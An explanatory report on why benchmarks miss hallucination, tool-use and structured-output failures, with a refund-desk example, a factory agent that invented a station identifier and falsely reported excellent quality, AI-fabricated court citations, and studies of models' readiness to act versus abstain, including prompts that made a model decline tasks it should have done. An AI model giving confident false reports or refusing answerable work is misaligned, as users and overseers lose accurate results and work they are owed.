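# Hallucination, Tool Use and Structured Output in Large Language Models: Why Benchmarks Miss Them and How to Test Them

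## What are these three behaviours, and what does it mean to call them unmeasured?

A large language model is a program that learns from large amounts of existing text and writes by repeatedly predicting what comes next. Most people know these models as chat assistants, but businesses also build them into other software, where they might read invoices, answer customers or fill in database entries with nobody checking each line.

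Three behaviours matter a great deal in that setting. The model must avoid *hallucination*, which means presenting as fact a plausible statement that is false or unsupported by the material it was given. In *tool use*, it must ask other software to look something up or carry out a task only when needed, and give that software the right details. It must also produce *structured output*, which is text in a set format that another program can read.

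Whether the usual tests of language models leave all three behaviours unmeasured depends on what those tests do and on what "unmeasured" means.

### How a classical task benchmark works

A classical task benchmark is a fixed set of questions or tasks, each scored right or wrong, with the share of right answers as the result. One item might read: "A shop refunds goods that arrive damaged if the customer reports it within 30 days. A blender arrived broken on 12 November and the customer wrote on 20 November. Is a refund due? (A) Yes. (B) No." The answer key for this item holds the letter A. The *harness*, meaning the software around the model in a test, sends the question to the model and collects the reply. A parser, a small piece of code, then searches the reply for a letter and compares it with the key. A match gives the item a score $s_i$ of 1 and anything else gives 0. Over $N$ items the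 result is the average:

$$\text{accuracy} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} s_i$$

The parser can affect a score more than one might expect. A model that correctly replies "Yes, refund it" will score 0 if the parser accepts only a letter. *When2Call* (Ross, Mahabaleshwarkar and Suhara, 2025), a test of when models should call tools, avoids using a parser. It computes the probability the model assigns to each of four candidate answers and takes the most probable as the model's choice, partly because the order and number of options can shift accuracy for reasons unrelated to skill. For closed models, it offers an alternative in which a second language model, a *judge model*, classifies the reply.

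Whatever the method, the average measures only how often the model's answers matched the key. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) compares such benchmarks to school exams with binary grading, which gives one point for a correct answer and none for a blank.

### Hallucination, and the question of what to check against

An imaginary online shop has an assistant that handles refunds. A customer writes that the blender from order 48213 arrived broken. The assistant has to look up the order, decide whether the shop owes a refund, and write a record of the decision to a database. According to the order record, the blender cost 59 dollars and arrived on 12 November.

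If the assistant tells the customer that the parcel came on 2 October, too long ago for a refund, it contradicts the record. If it adds that the courier left the parcel with a neighbour, and the record doesn't mention a neighbour, it goes beyond the record. Anyone with the record can catch both mistakes. But if the assistant says that the manufacturer recalled this blender in March, when there was no recall, the mistake is about the outside world and can't be checked against the order record. *A Survey on Hallucination in Large Language Models* (2023) calls failures against the supplied material *faithfulness hallucination* and failures against the world *factuality hallucination*. In an example of factuality hallucination, Kalai and colleagues asked DeepSeek-V3, an openly available model, for Kalai's birthday, and told it to answer only if it knew. It gave three different dates in three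 attempts, all wrong.

Researchers disagree about what counts as a hallucination. *A Unified Definition of Hallucination* (Liu, Gangal and colleagues, 2025) gives the hypothetical example of a model that reads a passage placing Sherlock Holmes at 221B Baker Street. When asked where Holmes lives, the model replies that he is fictional and has no real address. Someone who studies summaries would call that a hallucination because it contradicts the passage, while someone who studies general knowledge questions would call it correct.

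Their proposal is that every test should declare a reference world $W$ (what counts as true), a view (which part of that world the model has access to) and a conflict policy $P$ (which source wins when two disagree). An output $y$, given in response to an input $x$, hallucinates if at least one claim $c$ among its claims $C(y)$ comes out false:

$$\exists\, c \in C(y) \;\text{ such that }\; T_{W,P}(x,c) = \text{false}$$

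Here $T$ assigns each claim the value true, false or unknown. At the refund desk, $W$ would be the shop's database, the view would be the one order record, and the policy would be to trust the database over the customer's memory.

The story about the neighbour would not count as a hallucination under this definition, because its value is "unknown" rather than "false". Summarisation researchers have long counted such unsupported statements as hallucinations. Their rule seems better for a refund desk, because the customer will go to the neighbour's door whether the story is false or only unsupported. Unsupported statements therefore count as hallucinations in the rest of this report.

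*HalluLens* (Bang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) uses another definition. It defines hallucination as inconsistency with the input or with the model's training data, and treats plain factual error as a separate problem. For example, a model whose training data ends in September 2023 may answer that the latest Summer Olympics took place in Tokyo. That has been wrong since the Paris games of 2024, but *HalluLens* does not call it a hallucination because it agrees with the training data. The distinction helps developers decide what to repair. It is less useful to readers, who cannot inspect the training data and are misinformed either way, so this report counts the Tokyo answer as a hallucination.

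Kim, Gal and colleagues (2026), in *What Hallucinations Have We Measured?*, argue that only a confident error should be called a hallucination, because it gives the reader no warning, unlike a reply such as "I don't know". Declining to answer or act is *abstention*, not hallucination. Kim and colleagues audited papers with "hallucination" in the title from five major conferences and found that only 35% defined it as a confident or plausible error. The choice of definition "directly shapes what a benchmark measures", according to *How Do Uncertainty Estimators Align with Hallucination Occurrence in LLMs?* (2026).

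### One tool call, step by step

The assistant has no information about order 48213 until software fetches it. A *tool call* (or function call) is a model's machine-readable request to run an external function. It contains the function's name and its arguments, which are the details the function needs. OpenAI's developer guide *Function calling* divides the process into five steps.

The shop's developers first write a definition of each tool. Anthropic's *Define tools*, the equivalent guide for the Claude models, requires a name, a description and a schema for the inputs. Suppose the shop defines one tool, `get_order`, which takes an order number. The model provider's software inserts this definition into the prompt, ahead of the conversation. The model receives the tool only as text and has no access to the code behind it.

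Next the model generates a reply, which may be ordinary prose or a tool call. Here it should be a call, written in JSON, a plain-text notation for named fields and their values:

```json
{"name": "get_order", "arguments": {"order_id": "48213"}}
```

At this point, the model might skip the call and make up a delivery date. It might call `cancel_delivery`, a tool that nobody provided. If the customer forgot to give an order number, the model might invent one when it should ask for it. Anthropic warns developers that its Haiku models, which it recommends for straightforward tools, "may infer missing parameters". The term *tool hallucination* covers calling a tool that was not provided, inventing an argument, and reporting a result that no tool returned. Being able to write a correct call is a capability, while holding back when no call is appropriate is a propensity, meaning something the model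 tends to do.

So far nothing has happened in the shop's systems, because a model "never runs anything on its own", as Anthropic's *How tool use works* puts it. The test harness, or the shop's own application in a live product, executes the call by reading the name and arguments and querying the database. If the model invented an order number that does not exist, the query fails and somebody may notice. It is worse if the invented number belongs to another customer, because the query succeeds and returns an ordinary record for the wrong person.

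The code then sends the result back to the model. Each call carries an identifier, which Anthropic's *Handle tool calls* explains is used to match results with calls. This matters when a model makes several calls at once. The model's prompt now contains the tool definitions, the customer's message, the model's own call and the returned record. The record is now supplied material, so a tester can check the model's later statements against it.

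Finally, the model writes its reply to the customer, or makes another call if it needs more information. In its reply, it may still misreport the delivery date or tell the customer that the money is on its way when no software has sent it.

Some bad outcomes in this sequence are not hallucinations. Liu and colleagues separate false beliefs about the environment from poor decisions based on correct beliefs. If the assistant correctly states that the 30 days have passed and approves the refund anyway, it has broken the shop's policy without making anything up.

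Developers can remove some of these openings by design. OpenAI advises against making a model fill in arguments that the application already has. In its refund example, the customer has already picked the order from a menu, so the code should supply the order number and the refund function should take no arguments. This prevents the model from passing an invented order number to the function.

### A record that is valid and false

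The last job is the database record. *JSON Schema* is a standard language for stating which fields a JSON document must have and of what type. The shop's schema could be this short:

```json
{"type": "object",
 "properties": {"order_id": {"type": "string"}, "refund": {"type": "boolean"},
                "amount": {"type": "number"}},
 "required": ["order_id", "refund", "amount"],
 "additionalProperties": false}
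```

It demands exactly three fields: an order number as text, a true-or-false value for the refund, and a number for the amount. A correct record for the blender satisfies it:

```json
{"order_id": "48213", "refund": true, "amount": 59.00}
```

So does this one:

```json
{"order_id": "48213", "refund": true, "amount": 95.00}
```

If a model records 95 dollars instead of 59, the shop overpays by 36 dollars. A program that checks records against the schema accepts either value because both are numbers. *The Structured Output Benchmark* (Singh, Khurdula et al., 2026) reports the same kind of error in real model output. A meeting transcript gave the target market for a new product as people aged 15 to 35, but a model returned "25 to 35" in a valid JSON field.

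Structured output has three levels of correctness. The text must be valid JSON, it must match the schema, and its values must be right. Anthropic's *Structured outputs* promises the first two through constrained decoding, which blocks any text that would break the required form. No schema can guarantee the third, *value accuracy*, which is the share of fields whose values are correct. OpenAI's *Structured outputs* says that output that follows the schema "can still contain mistakes".

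A schema can lead a model to hallucinate. Suppose a customer writes only to thank the shop. The schema above still requires an order number and an amount, so a model that must follow it has no direct way to abstain and may invent them. OpenAI warns that this can happen when the input is unrelated to the schema. Developers can give the model a way to abstain by allowing a field to be `null`, JSON's marker for an empty value, and telling the model when to use it.

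The three behaviours overlap. A tool call is itself structured output, since its arguments have to follow the tool's schema. OpenAI's strict mode for tool calls uses its structured output feature, and Anthropic lists needing output in a guaranteed form as one reason to use a tool. A valid tool call can also contain a hallucination, such as an invented order number. The JSON parses, the arguments match the schema and the tool exists, so a test that checks only form would pass the call.

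### Three meanings of "unmeasured"

In its strongest sense, "unmeasured" means that no test exists. A single test is enough to refute that claim, and such gaps tend to close quickly. Ross and colleagues pointed out that two earlier tool-use benchmarks checked whether a model held back from an inappropriate call but not what it did instead, such as asking a question or making up an answer. Their own benchmark measures that. In 2025, Bang and colleagues wrote that no benchmark adequately measured hallucination against training data, and introduced one in the same paper.

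In a weaker sense, a behaviour is unmeasured when a test for it exists but the result is hidden in a single overall score. Singh and colleagues' benchmark does this, contrary to its purpose. Its overall score averages seven measures, several of which concern form. GPT-5.4 scores highest at 0.870, and the open-weight model GLM-4.7 scores 0.861. Yet GLM-4.7 gets more values right (0.804 against 0.798) and returns more records without any error (0.508 against 0.469 on the text and image tasks). GPT-5.4 leads because it follows the schema more reliably. The differences are small, and the scoring is strict enough to mark "United States" wrong where the key has "American", but a company that chose a model by the overall score would be favouring form over correct values. Similarly, Kim and colleagues found that most papers on hallucination report a single error rate, which can count an admission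 of uncertainty the same as a confident falsehood.

It may also be that good tests exist and give separate results for these behaviours, but few developers report those results or try to improve them. Kalai and colleagues cite the 2025 AI Index, a yearly survey of the field, which found that hallucination benchmarks "have struggled to gain traction within the AI community". They doubt that more hallucination tests would change much while the benchmarks that dominate the leaderboards keep rewarding guesses. This evidence is from 2025 and covers only hallucination.

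Each meaning of "unmeasured" calls for a different fix. If no test exists, someone has to build one, but a buried result only has to be reported separately. Neglect is harder to fix because it requires changing what developers compete on. Different meanings may well apply to hallucination, tool use and structured output, so the following sections examine which, if any, fits each behaviour.

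## Why do these behaviours matter once a model is deployed?

A wrong answer on a benchmark only lowers the model's score, but in a live product a person or a program uses the answer, and the damage depends on what they do with it.

A customer at the refund desk who is told about the invented recall can't easily check it, and a true reply would have read the same. The customer may then drop the refund claim and wait for a recall payment that will never come.

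Often nobody reads a model's tool calls. If the model passes the wrong order number to a function that issues refunds, the function pays whoever placed that order, because it has no access to the model's conversation with the customer.

A false database record causes harm later, when someone relies on it. The 95-dollar refund is stored among thousands of correct ones, and accounting software adds it to a monthly total. A manager then uses that total to judge a supplier without having seen the customer's message.

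### Why a silent error costs more than a crash

If the model had written "ninety-five dollars" in the amount field, the schema check would have rejected the record. That error is easy to handle because the program stops where the fault is, the log shows which record caused it, and the application can ask the model to try again before any money moves. When a wrong number passes the check, nobody has a reason to look for the error.

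A wrong number takes more work to correct the longer it goes unnoticed. Suppose the shop issues 200 refunds a day and the model gets the amount wrong in 1% of them. If those errors crash the program, staff deal with two failures a day. If the program accepts them and an auditor notices a discrepancy after 90 days, 180 of the 18,000 refund records in the database are wrong. Nothing marks the bad ones, so someone has to check all 18,000 against the original orders.

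A crash can also be expensive, for example when it stops a payment run and delays everyone's payment, but staff learn of it when it happens.

### An invented station in a simulated factory

*The Semantic Training Gap* (Chethan, 2026) describes a silent error of this kind from start to finish. Chethan works for Siemens's industrial software business and was developing an *agent*, a model that carries out a task through a series of tool calls. The agent answered questions about a simulated factory, which fills a database with the sort of records a real plant would produce.

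A user asked the agent for "non-conformance trends for the bonding station". Bonding is the step where parts are glued together, and a non-conformance is a part or process that fails inspection. The agent called an analytics tool that required a station identifier, and it supplied `BOND-1`. The line's stations were S1 to S6, and the bonding station was S4.

A database query for a station that doesn't exist is perfectly legal, and this one returned zero rows. The agent took the empty result to mean that the station had recorded no failures, and it reported that quality there was excellent. In fact the bonding station had the highest rate of non-conformance reports on the line that week. (Chethan also writes that the reply included a chart of failure modes, which is hard to square with a finding of no failures. The paper doesn't explain this.)

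Every step in this chain was well formed. The tool accepted any text as an identifier, so the query ran with `BOND-1`. The tool's design was partly to blame, because it returned the same empty result for a station that didn't exist as for a station with no faults. Chethan's remedy includes a check that rejects an unknown identifier before the query runs and returns the list of valid ones, so that the agent can try again with S4.

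To find out how often the model invented identifiers, Chethan ran 72 questions through the system, one for each of 12 tools in six simulated businesses (five kinds of factory and a warehouse). The model was Qwen3-32B, a fairly small open-weight model. The questions used ordinary phrases such as "the bonding station", so the model had to work out the identifier itself. Chethan ran the same questions twice. In one run the tools accepted any text. In the other, the schema listed the only permitted values, which JSON Schema calls an `enum`:

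```json
{"station_id": {"type": "string",
                "enum": ["S1", "S2", "S3", "S4", "S5", "S6"]}}
```

With free text, the model invented 31 of the 72 identifiers (43%), all plausible names such as `CNC-BAY-A` and `TABLET-PRESS-1`. With the list, it invented none, and all 72 calls returned correct results.

According to the paper's text, 27 of the 31 invented identifiers led to an empty result that the agent read as "no data available" or "no issues found". Only four caused a database error that somebody might notice. The paper's results table lists the 27 empty results separately from the 31 inventions, so the exact split is uncertain, but silent failures far outnumber the four visible ones either way.

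The list both blocked invented values and told the model the real ones, which makes the fall from 43% to zero less surprising. In the free-text run, the tool definition gave no identifiers, so the model should have asked the user or looked the station up. The 43% therefore largely measures how readily this model guesses. Chethan warns against applying the figure to other models and concedes that a plain list of permitted values would probably have achieved most of the improvement without the rest of the proposed system.

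### Invented citations in court

The factory was simulated, but courts have documented many real cases of hallucination, because judges publish their reasons when they catch a false citation. In 2023 a federal judge in Manhattan sanctioned two lawyers for filing a brief full of cases that ChatGPT had made up. Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such decisions from around the world.

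The database of court decisions involving AI hallucinations held an estimated 712 decisions in late December 2025, about 90% of them written that year, according to Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025). By early May 2026 it held 1,398, and by mid-November it held more than 2,000, according to Hicks's *How to Check AI’s Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (2026). Most involve people representing themselves, but more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

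These numbers don't give an error rate for the models. With a few exceptions, Charlotin includes a decision only if the court found or implied that someone had relied on hallucinated material, so the database misses every invented citation that nobody noticed. It also doesn't count the filings in which AI caused no problems, which are probably much more common than they used to be. Stanford HAI's *AI Might Be Flooding State Court Houses* reports signs of AI-assisted drafting in more than a third of the 2026 complaints that researchers examined from Santa Clara County, up from almost none in 2022. Even that estimate depends on method, since one detector flagged between 10% and 98% of the same complaints, depending on its settings. The rise in court cases could come entirely from wider use and closer scrutiny.

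A false citation can be expensive. One US court ordered a lawyer to pay more than 55,000 dollars for the time opposing counsel spent on AI fabrications, according to UIC Law Library's *Flood of AI-Related Sanctions Persist*. In England and Wales, the Bureau of Investigative Journalism searched published judgments and found at least 25 cases in 2026 with undisclosed AI use or other AI problems, according to a Guardian report summarised in Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026). In one of them, a 21-million-dollar dispute between two Nigerian oil companies, a barrister based an argument on a ruling that an AI had invented and attributed to a senior judge. Not all 25 cases involved hallucinations. In another, a police officer had used Microsoft's Copilot to write an emotional victim statement.

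### Can the surrounding system catch these errors?

A developer might reply that the company should have caught all of these errors, just as a sensible company checks its employees' work because people make mistakes too. On this view, how often a model hallucinates on its own matters little, because customers use the model only as part of a product, with validators that reject bad values, retrieval that supplies the facts, and people who review the output.

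This approach has considerable merit. In Chethan's test, a list of permitted identifiers removed every invented identifier without any change to the model. Hicks's organisation, the Free Law Project, offers developers a free service that compares the citations in a brief with more than 18 million known citations and flags those it can't find. The service dates from 2024, too late to help the Manhattan lawyers, but it can flag made-up cases like theirs before a brief is filed.

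Checks also multiply. If a model makes an error 5% of the time, and three checks each catch 90% of errors independently of one another, the share of outputs with an uncaught error is

$$0.05 \times 0.1^3 = 0.00005$$

or 5 in 100,000.

These checks do not fail independently. A plausible, well-formed but wrong value is hard for all of them to catch, so an error that gets past one is more likely than the average error to get past the next.

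As with the 95-dollar refund, a validator can't check whether a permitted value is the right one. If the factory agent had asked for S3, the riveting station, the call would have passed and returned real data about the wrong machine, which might be worse than an empty result. Three of the free-text calls in Chethan's test used a real identifier from the wrong simulated business. Citation checks have the same limit. Hicks points out that looking up a citation shows that the case exists, but not that it supports the lawyer's point, and that checking whether a later court has overturned it requires a different tool. Princeton CITP's *Can AI reduce burdens on courts by automatically verifying citations?* adds that a citation can lead to a real case other than the one the lawyer named. A validator also needs a correct list, and Chethan notes that in an older factory with undocumented systems,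 someone would first have to compile one.

Retrieval means fetching relevant documents and putting them in the model's prompt, so it doesn't have to answer from memory. This helps when the model lacks a fact, but the model can still misread the document or add to it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) cites a 2025 study by Varun Magesh and colleagues, which found that legal research tools with retrieval hallucinated in 17% to 33% of their responses. Today's tools may do better, but Charlotin's entries for April 2026 still include false citations in filings where the lawyer had used a commercial legal product (CoCounsel or a LexisNexis tool). Retrieval can also fetch the wrong thing. The factory agent consulted the database before it answered, and the empty result only made its false report look better supported.

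Human review ought to catch what the other checks miss, because only a careful reader can tell that a real case doesn't support the argument. But reviewers need time and usually some reason for doubt, and a fluent paragraph with a properly formatted citation gives them no reason to doubt it. Fabricated citations can get past even people whose job includes checking sources. In May 2026 the Supreme Court of the US state of Georgia threw out a trial judge's order in a case where Charlotin lists both the prosecutor and the judge as having used AI-generated material with fabricated citations. In Québec, a court annulled an arbitrator's decision because it relied on authorities that didn't exist.

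Courts are also unusually well suited to human review, because the opposing lawyer has a strong reason to look for mistakes and the cases are on public record. No opposing party checks a refund record, and a plant manager who reads that the bonding station has no faults is unlikely to check the database.

So the developer is partly right. A company that enforces a schema and a list of valid identifiers has less need to know how often a model breaks the format or invents a name. It still needs to know how often the model picks the wrong permitted value or makes a claim that its documents don't support, because its safeguards won't catch those errors.

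### What the EU Code of Practice lists

European regulators include two of the three behaviours in their guidance. The EU's AI Act places legal duties on companies that provide general-purpose AI models, and the voluntary Code of Practice of July 2025 sets out one way to meet them. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Anthropic, Google and OpenAI. Elon Musk's xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

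That chapter concerns only models "with systemic risk", which are currently those whose training took more than $10^{25}$ arithmetic operations, according to CSET (2025), a research centre at Georgetown University. In the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, the experts who led the drafting say they assumed that only about 5 to 15 companies would have these duties. The chapter applies to companies that provide such models, not to products that other businesses build on them, so it would not cover the shop with the refund assistant.

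Appendix 1.3 of the chapter groups possible sources of systemic risk. It lists the ability to use tools as a model capability, and a tendency to "hallucinate" and "lack of performance reliability" as model propensities. It also lists access to tools as an *affordance*, meaning something that a model's configuration or surroundings make possible. The appendix doesn't mention structured output, though one could argue that a model which fills valid fields with false values lacks reliability.

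The appendix describes its entries as "non-exhaustive, potential" sources of risk. Companies consult them when working out how a model might cause large-scale harm, but a model does not have to pass them as benchmarks. Signatories must always assess four risks: chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats; loss of human control; cyberattacks; and harmful manipulation. Hallucination counts only if it contributes to one of these or to another risk of similar scale, so a few thousand wrong refunds would not qualify.

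The Code was still voluntary in late 2026, but the law behind it had become enforceable. Since 2 August 2026, the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents, run its own evaluations of models and request corrective measures (Martino Lena, 2026, *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices*). Fines can reach 3% of global turnover or 15 million euros (Stan, 2026, *The EU can now inspect AI models*). The office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). For companies that signed the Code, the Commission focuses on whether they follow it. A signatory that identifies hallucination as part of a systemic risk must therefore evaluate that risk, but Appendix 1.3 doesn't prescribe a test. Martino Lena argues that companies still largely decide for themselves what counts as a conclusive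 evaluation.

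## How does measuring a tendency differ from measuring an ability?

Tool use and hallucination each involve both capability and propensity, although the EU Code of Practice's classification of tool use as a capability and hallucination as a propensity is a useful start.

A capability is what a model can do when given a task, while a propensity is what it tends to do when it has several options. *Capabilities Ain't All You Need* (Romero-Alvarado, Martínez-Plumed and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes the two by how they affect success. More of a capability never makes success less likely, but too much or too little of a propensity can. Nobody can observe either directly, so testers infer them from patterns of answers. A model can also have a capability and fail to show it, and an unhelpful tendency is one possible cause. *A Conceptual Framework for AI Capability Evaluations* (2025) calls having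 a capability "competence" and showing it successfully "performance".

Hallucination involves both ability and tendency. DeepSeek-V3 gave wrong dates for Kalai's birthday because it lacked the knowledge and tended to answer anyway. *Machine Psychometrics* (2026) also distinguishes missing knowledge from too low a threshold for answering. Developers can reduce the gaps in a model's knowledge, but some facts will always be missing, and the model can avoid errors about those only by declining to answer.

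Tool use also involves ability and tendency. Writing a valid call and noticing that an order number is missing both take skill, but whether the model then asks for the number or guesses it depends partly on how readily it acts.

Producing structured output is mostly a matter of ability, but whether a model leaves a field empty when it should is a matter of tendency. There is little evidence of a general tendency to fill such fields. The closest example is in *AgentAbstain* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), a test of when models should hold back. A request for World Bank data left out the year, and records existed for several years. Google's Gemini 3 Flash picked 2020 without mentioning that the year was missing. The year was a tool argument rather than a field in a database record, and annotators chose the case as an illustration, so we can't infer from it how common the behaviour is.

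### Telling inability from readiness

Suppose two refund assistants each handle 200 messages. In 100 of them the assistant should look up an order, and in the other 100 it shouldn't, perhaps because the customer only wrote to say thanks. The cautious assistant looks up an order for 40 of the messages that require it and 10 of those that don't. The eager assistant does so for 90 and 60, respectively. Both choose correctly 130 times out of 200, so each would score 65% on a benchmark, even though the cautious assistant should look up orders more often and the eager one less often.

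Signal detection theory, which psychologists use to study perception, replaces the single score with two numbers. Let $H$ be the share of warranted cases in which the model acts and $F$ the share of unwarranted cases in which it acts:

$$d' = z(H) - z(F), \qquad c = -\tfrac{1}{2}\,[\,z(H) + z(F)\,]$$

The function $z$ turns a share into a position on a bell curve, where a share of one half is at zero. *Sensitivity*, $d'$, measures how well the model tells the two kinds of case apart. The *criterion*, $c$, measures how much evidence the model needs before it acts. Both assistants have a sensitivity of about 1.03, but their criteria are +0.77 and −0.77.

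Two models with similar accuracy can differ in how readily they call a tool. *Sensitivity or Criterion?* (Dong, Hu and colleagues, 2026) compared two small models on When2Call, a tool-calling test by Ross and colleagues. Gemma-2-9b scored 0.65 and Phi-3.5-mini scored 0.64 when accuracy was averaged over the cases that warranted a call and the cases that didn't. But Gemma rarely called the tool even when it should have, while Phi called it on most examples.

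Larger models show the same split. In *AgentAbstain*, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 had nearly equal sensitivity (1.78 and 1.73) but different criteria. Liu and colleagues reverse the sign of the criterion, so a higher score means a model is readier to act. GPT-5.5 scored 0.47 and Opus scored 0.01, which is almost exactly neutral.

Dong and colleagues also built their own test, with 1,880 yes-or-no questions such as whether to run a humidifier in a very dry room or a dangerously wet one. Across 44 open models, sensitivity generally rose with size within a family, as one would expect of an ability, but size did not determine the criterion. Two releases of Mistral-Small with the same number of parameters had criteria on opposite sides of neutral, with one biased against acting and the other biased toward it.

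### One curve for ability, another for tendency

The standard model of ability comes from *item response theory*, a method for analysing exams. It gives the probability that a test taker answers a question correctly:

$$P = \sigma(a(\theta - b)), \qquad \sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

Here $\theta$ is the test taker's ability, $b$ is the question's difficulty, and $a$ sets how sharply success depends on the gap between them. The chance of success never falls as ability rises. It is one half when ability equals difficulty. With $a = 1$, it is 0.88 for a model two units above the difficulty and 0.98 for a model four units above.

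Readiness to answer needs a different curve because a model can have too much or too little of it. For example, a customer might ask when a blender arrived and why the courier left it in the rain, but the order record gives only the date. A good reply states the date and says that the record doesn't give a reason. A model that is too ready to answer makes up a reason, while one that is too reluctant declines the whole question, even though the date is in its prompt.

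Romero-Alvarado and colleagues therefore give each question a band, from a lower limit $b_l$ to an upper limit $b_u$, within which a tendency $\theta$ leads to success. They multiply a curve that rises through the lower limit by one that falls through the upper limit:

$$P = A\,\sigma(a'(\theta - b_l))\,\sigma(a'(b_u - \theta))$$

Without an adjustment (that is, with $A = 1$ and $a' = a = 1$), the highest possible chance of success would depend on the width of the band. It would be 0.91 for a band from −2 to 4 but only 0.39 for a band from 0 to 1, even for a model exactly in the middle. Simply scaling the narrow curve up to a peak of 1 would create another problem, because a model at the very edge of the band would then succeed 94% of the time and the limits would mean little. The paper's solution adjusts both the height and the steepness, using half the band's width, $r = (b_u - b_l)/2$:

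$$a' = a + e^{1/r} - 1, \qquad A = \frac{1}{\sigma(a'r)^2}$$

The factor $A$ scales the peak to 1, and the larger $a'$ steepens the sides of narrow bands so that the probability of success at each limit stays close to one half. For the band from −2 to 4 with $a = 1$, $r$ is 3, $a'$ is about 1.40 and $A$ is about 1.03. A model's probability of success is then 1 at the midpoint, $\theta = 1$, about 0.52 at the lower limit, $\theta = -2$, and about 0.20 at $\theta = 5$, one unit beyond the upper limit.

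If the upper limit goes to infinity, the falling curve becomes 1 everywhere and the formula reduces to the ability model, which is the special case where having more is never harmful.

The position of the band depends on the task and on any penalty the scoring rule gives for wrong answers. Its width also matters. Suppose one question is a spelling question that a model can pass whatever its appetite for risk, and another is a gamble that only a perfectly neutral model gets right. Both bands have a midpoint of 0, so the two questions would look the same if each were described only by its midpoint.

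An experiment by Liu and colleagues shows both sides of the curve in practice. *AgentAbstain* consists of pairs of tasks, one that the model should carry out and a near copy that it should decline or query. The researchers added a policy to the prompt telling the model to check each request and never guess missing details. Gemini 3 Flash, which had been too ready to act, went from 40.1% of pairs fully correct to 62.9%. Opus 4.7 was near neutral to begin with, and the same policy pushed it too far. It held back correctly more often (92.9% of the time, up from 79.0%) but completed only 56.4% of the tasks it should have done, down from 76.1%. Its share of correct pairs fell from 59.1% to 51.2%, while its sensitivity barely changed. (Gemini's sensitivity rose, so for that model the policy did more than shift a threshold.)

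### Shifting tendencies with prompts

Romero-Alvarado and colleagues tested their model on four propensities: a preference for red over blue, risk aversion, introversion, and *ultracrepidarianism*, the habit of answering beyond one's knowledge. They used ten open language models from six families (Llama, Gemma, Ministral, Qwen, Nemotron and distilled versions of DeepSeek-R1), plus OpenAI's GPT-4o and o1. None of these language models is close to the best of late 2026.

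The researchers kept their 1,412 multiple-choice questions easy, so that a wrong choice would reflect a tendency and not a lack of skill. In one question, a journalist asks an economist how an experimental biomedical technology will affect financial markets. The economist could give a confident analysis, admit to lacking expertise and suggest someone who has it, or talk about inflation instead. GPT-4.1 used a written rubric to assign each question a band on a scale from −3 to +3. This question's band was −3 to +2, so only a model with an extreme tendency to over-answer would fail.

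Each model then answered the questions under seven system prompts (standing instructions that come before the conversation) and with no system prompt. The seven prompts ranged from an absolute preference in one direction to an absolute preference in the other. The researchers then calculated the value of $\theta$ that made the observed right and wrong answers most likely.

The measured tendency usually followed the prompts. For most combinations of model and propensity, the correlation between the requested and measured levels was at least 0.9. Gemma 3's ultracrepidarianism rose from −1.72 under the most cautious prompt to 1.67 under the boldest, a little over half the requested change. Llama 3.2, however, stayed slightly below zero even under the boldest prompt, and the paper does not establish whether it couldn't follow the instruction or resisted it. For o1 under the most cautious prompt,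 the estimate was −13.68 with a standard error of 393, so the answers barely constrained it.

These correlations show that scores on the scale change when behaviour changes, but they are weaker evidence that the scale measures a natural disposition. One of the risk prompts is an instruction to choose the safer option unless the risky one offers a massive advantage. That comes close to dictating the answers, so a high score could partly reflect how well the model follows instructions.

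Romero-Alvarado and colleagues criticise earlier tests in which models say what they would do in imaginary situations, but their own questions do the same and also list the options. Picking "admit your lack of expertise" from a list is easier than volunteering it when someone asks for a person's birthday.

### Does tendency help to predict success?

If propensities matter, accounting for them should improve predictions of which questions a model will get right. To test this, Romero-Alvarado and colleagues trained an *assessor*, a separate program that predicts whether a model will answer a question correctly. They used 360 questions, each with a passage. Half the passages didn't contain the answer, and in those cases the correct response was to say that the question was unanswerable. They tested ten models under cautious, neutral and bold prompts.

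One version of the assessor received 18 ratings of the abilities each question required. Another version received the same ratings and the question's ultracrepidarianism band. The paper scores them by AUROC, the probability that an assessor ranks a question the model got right above one it got wrong. AUROC is 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking.

| Prompt | Ability ratings only | With ultracrepidarianism band |
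|---|---|---|
| Cautious (−2) | 0.686 | 0.703 |
| Neutral (0) | 0.673 | 0.689 |
| Bold (+2) | 0.670 | 0.689 |

The average gains are small and fairly steady, but individual models vary. Under the bold prompt, Gemma 3's score rose from 0.815 to 0.864, while GPT-4o's fell from 0.633 to 0.613.

The researchers also used six existing benchmarks that nobody had designed around a propensity, including questions from the LSAT and SAT exams. They added bands for introversion, risk aversion and ultracrepidarianism together. When the assessor had trained on questions from the same benchmarks, the bands improved its score by only 0.0015, which could easily be chance. When it had to predict results on a benchmark it had never seen, the gain was 0.019, with improvements for 10 of the 12 models. The second result is more useful because a developer usually wants to know how a model will do on something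 new.

The paper's abstract makes the stronger claim that propensities estimated on one benchmark predict behaviour on held-out tasks. The assessor experiments don't quite test this, because the added inputs were bands describing the questions, not the $\theta$ values measured with the multiple-choice sets. The experiments show that knowing which questions lead a model to over-answer helps the assessor. They don't show whether a model's measured score of, say, 0.6 would predict how often it invents an answer on other tasks.

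### What the October 2026 battery adds

A team that includes some of the same researchers has since extended the method from four propensities to 28. *A Battery for AI Propensity Measurement* (Romero, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides a rubric for each propensity and a total of 8,376 synthetic questions, including 252 on ultracrepidarianism. Other researchers can use the rubrics to annotate their own benchmarks. None of the 28 specifically covers readiness to call a tool or fill an empty field.

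The battery also provides a check on the annotation, because GPT-4o wrote each question to fit a particular band and GPT-5.1 then assigned a band without seeing the intended one. The intended and assigned bands matched exactly on 30.5% of questions and were within one level of each other at both ends on 83.2%. A one-level difference still matters, since the scale has only seven levels.

The disagreements are concentrated in bands from −3 to 0, which should separate a neutral model from a slightly over-eager one. The exact match rate there was only 8.8%. In the earlier experiments, all twelve models had ultracrepidarianism scores between −0.71 and 0.64 when they received no system prompt. If the battery behaves similarly, its bands are least certain near the scores of ordinary models.

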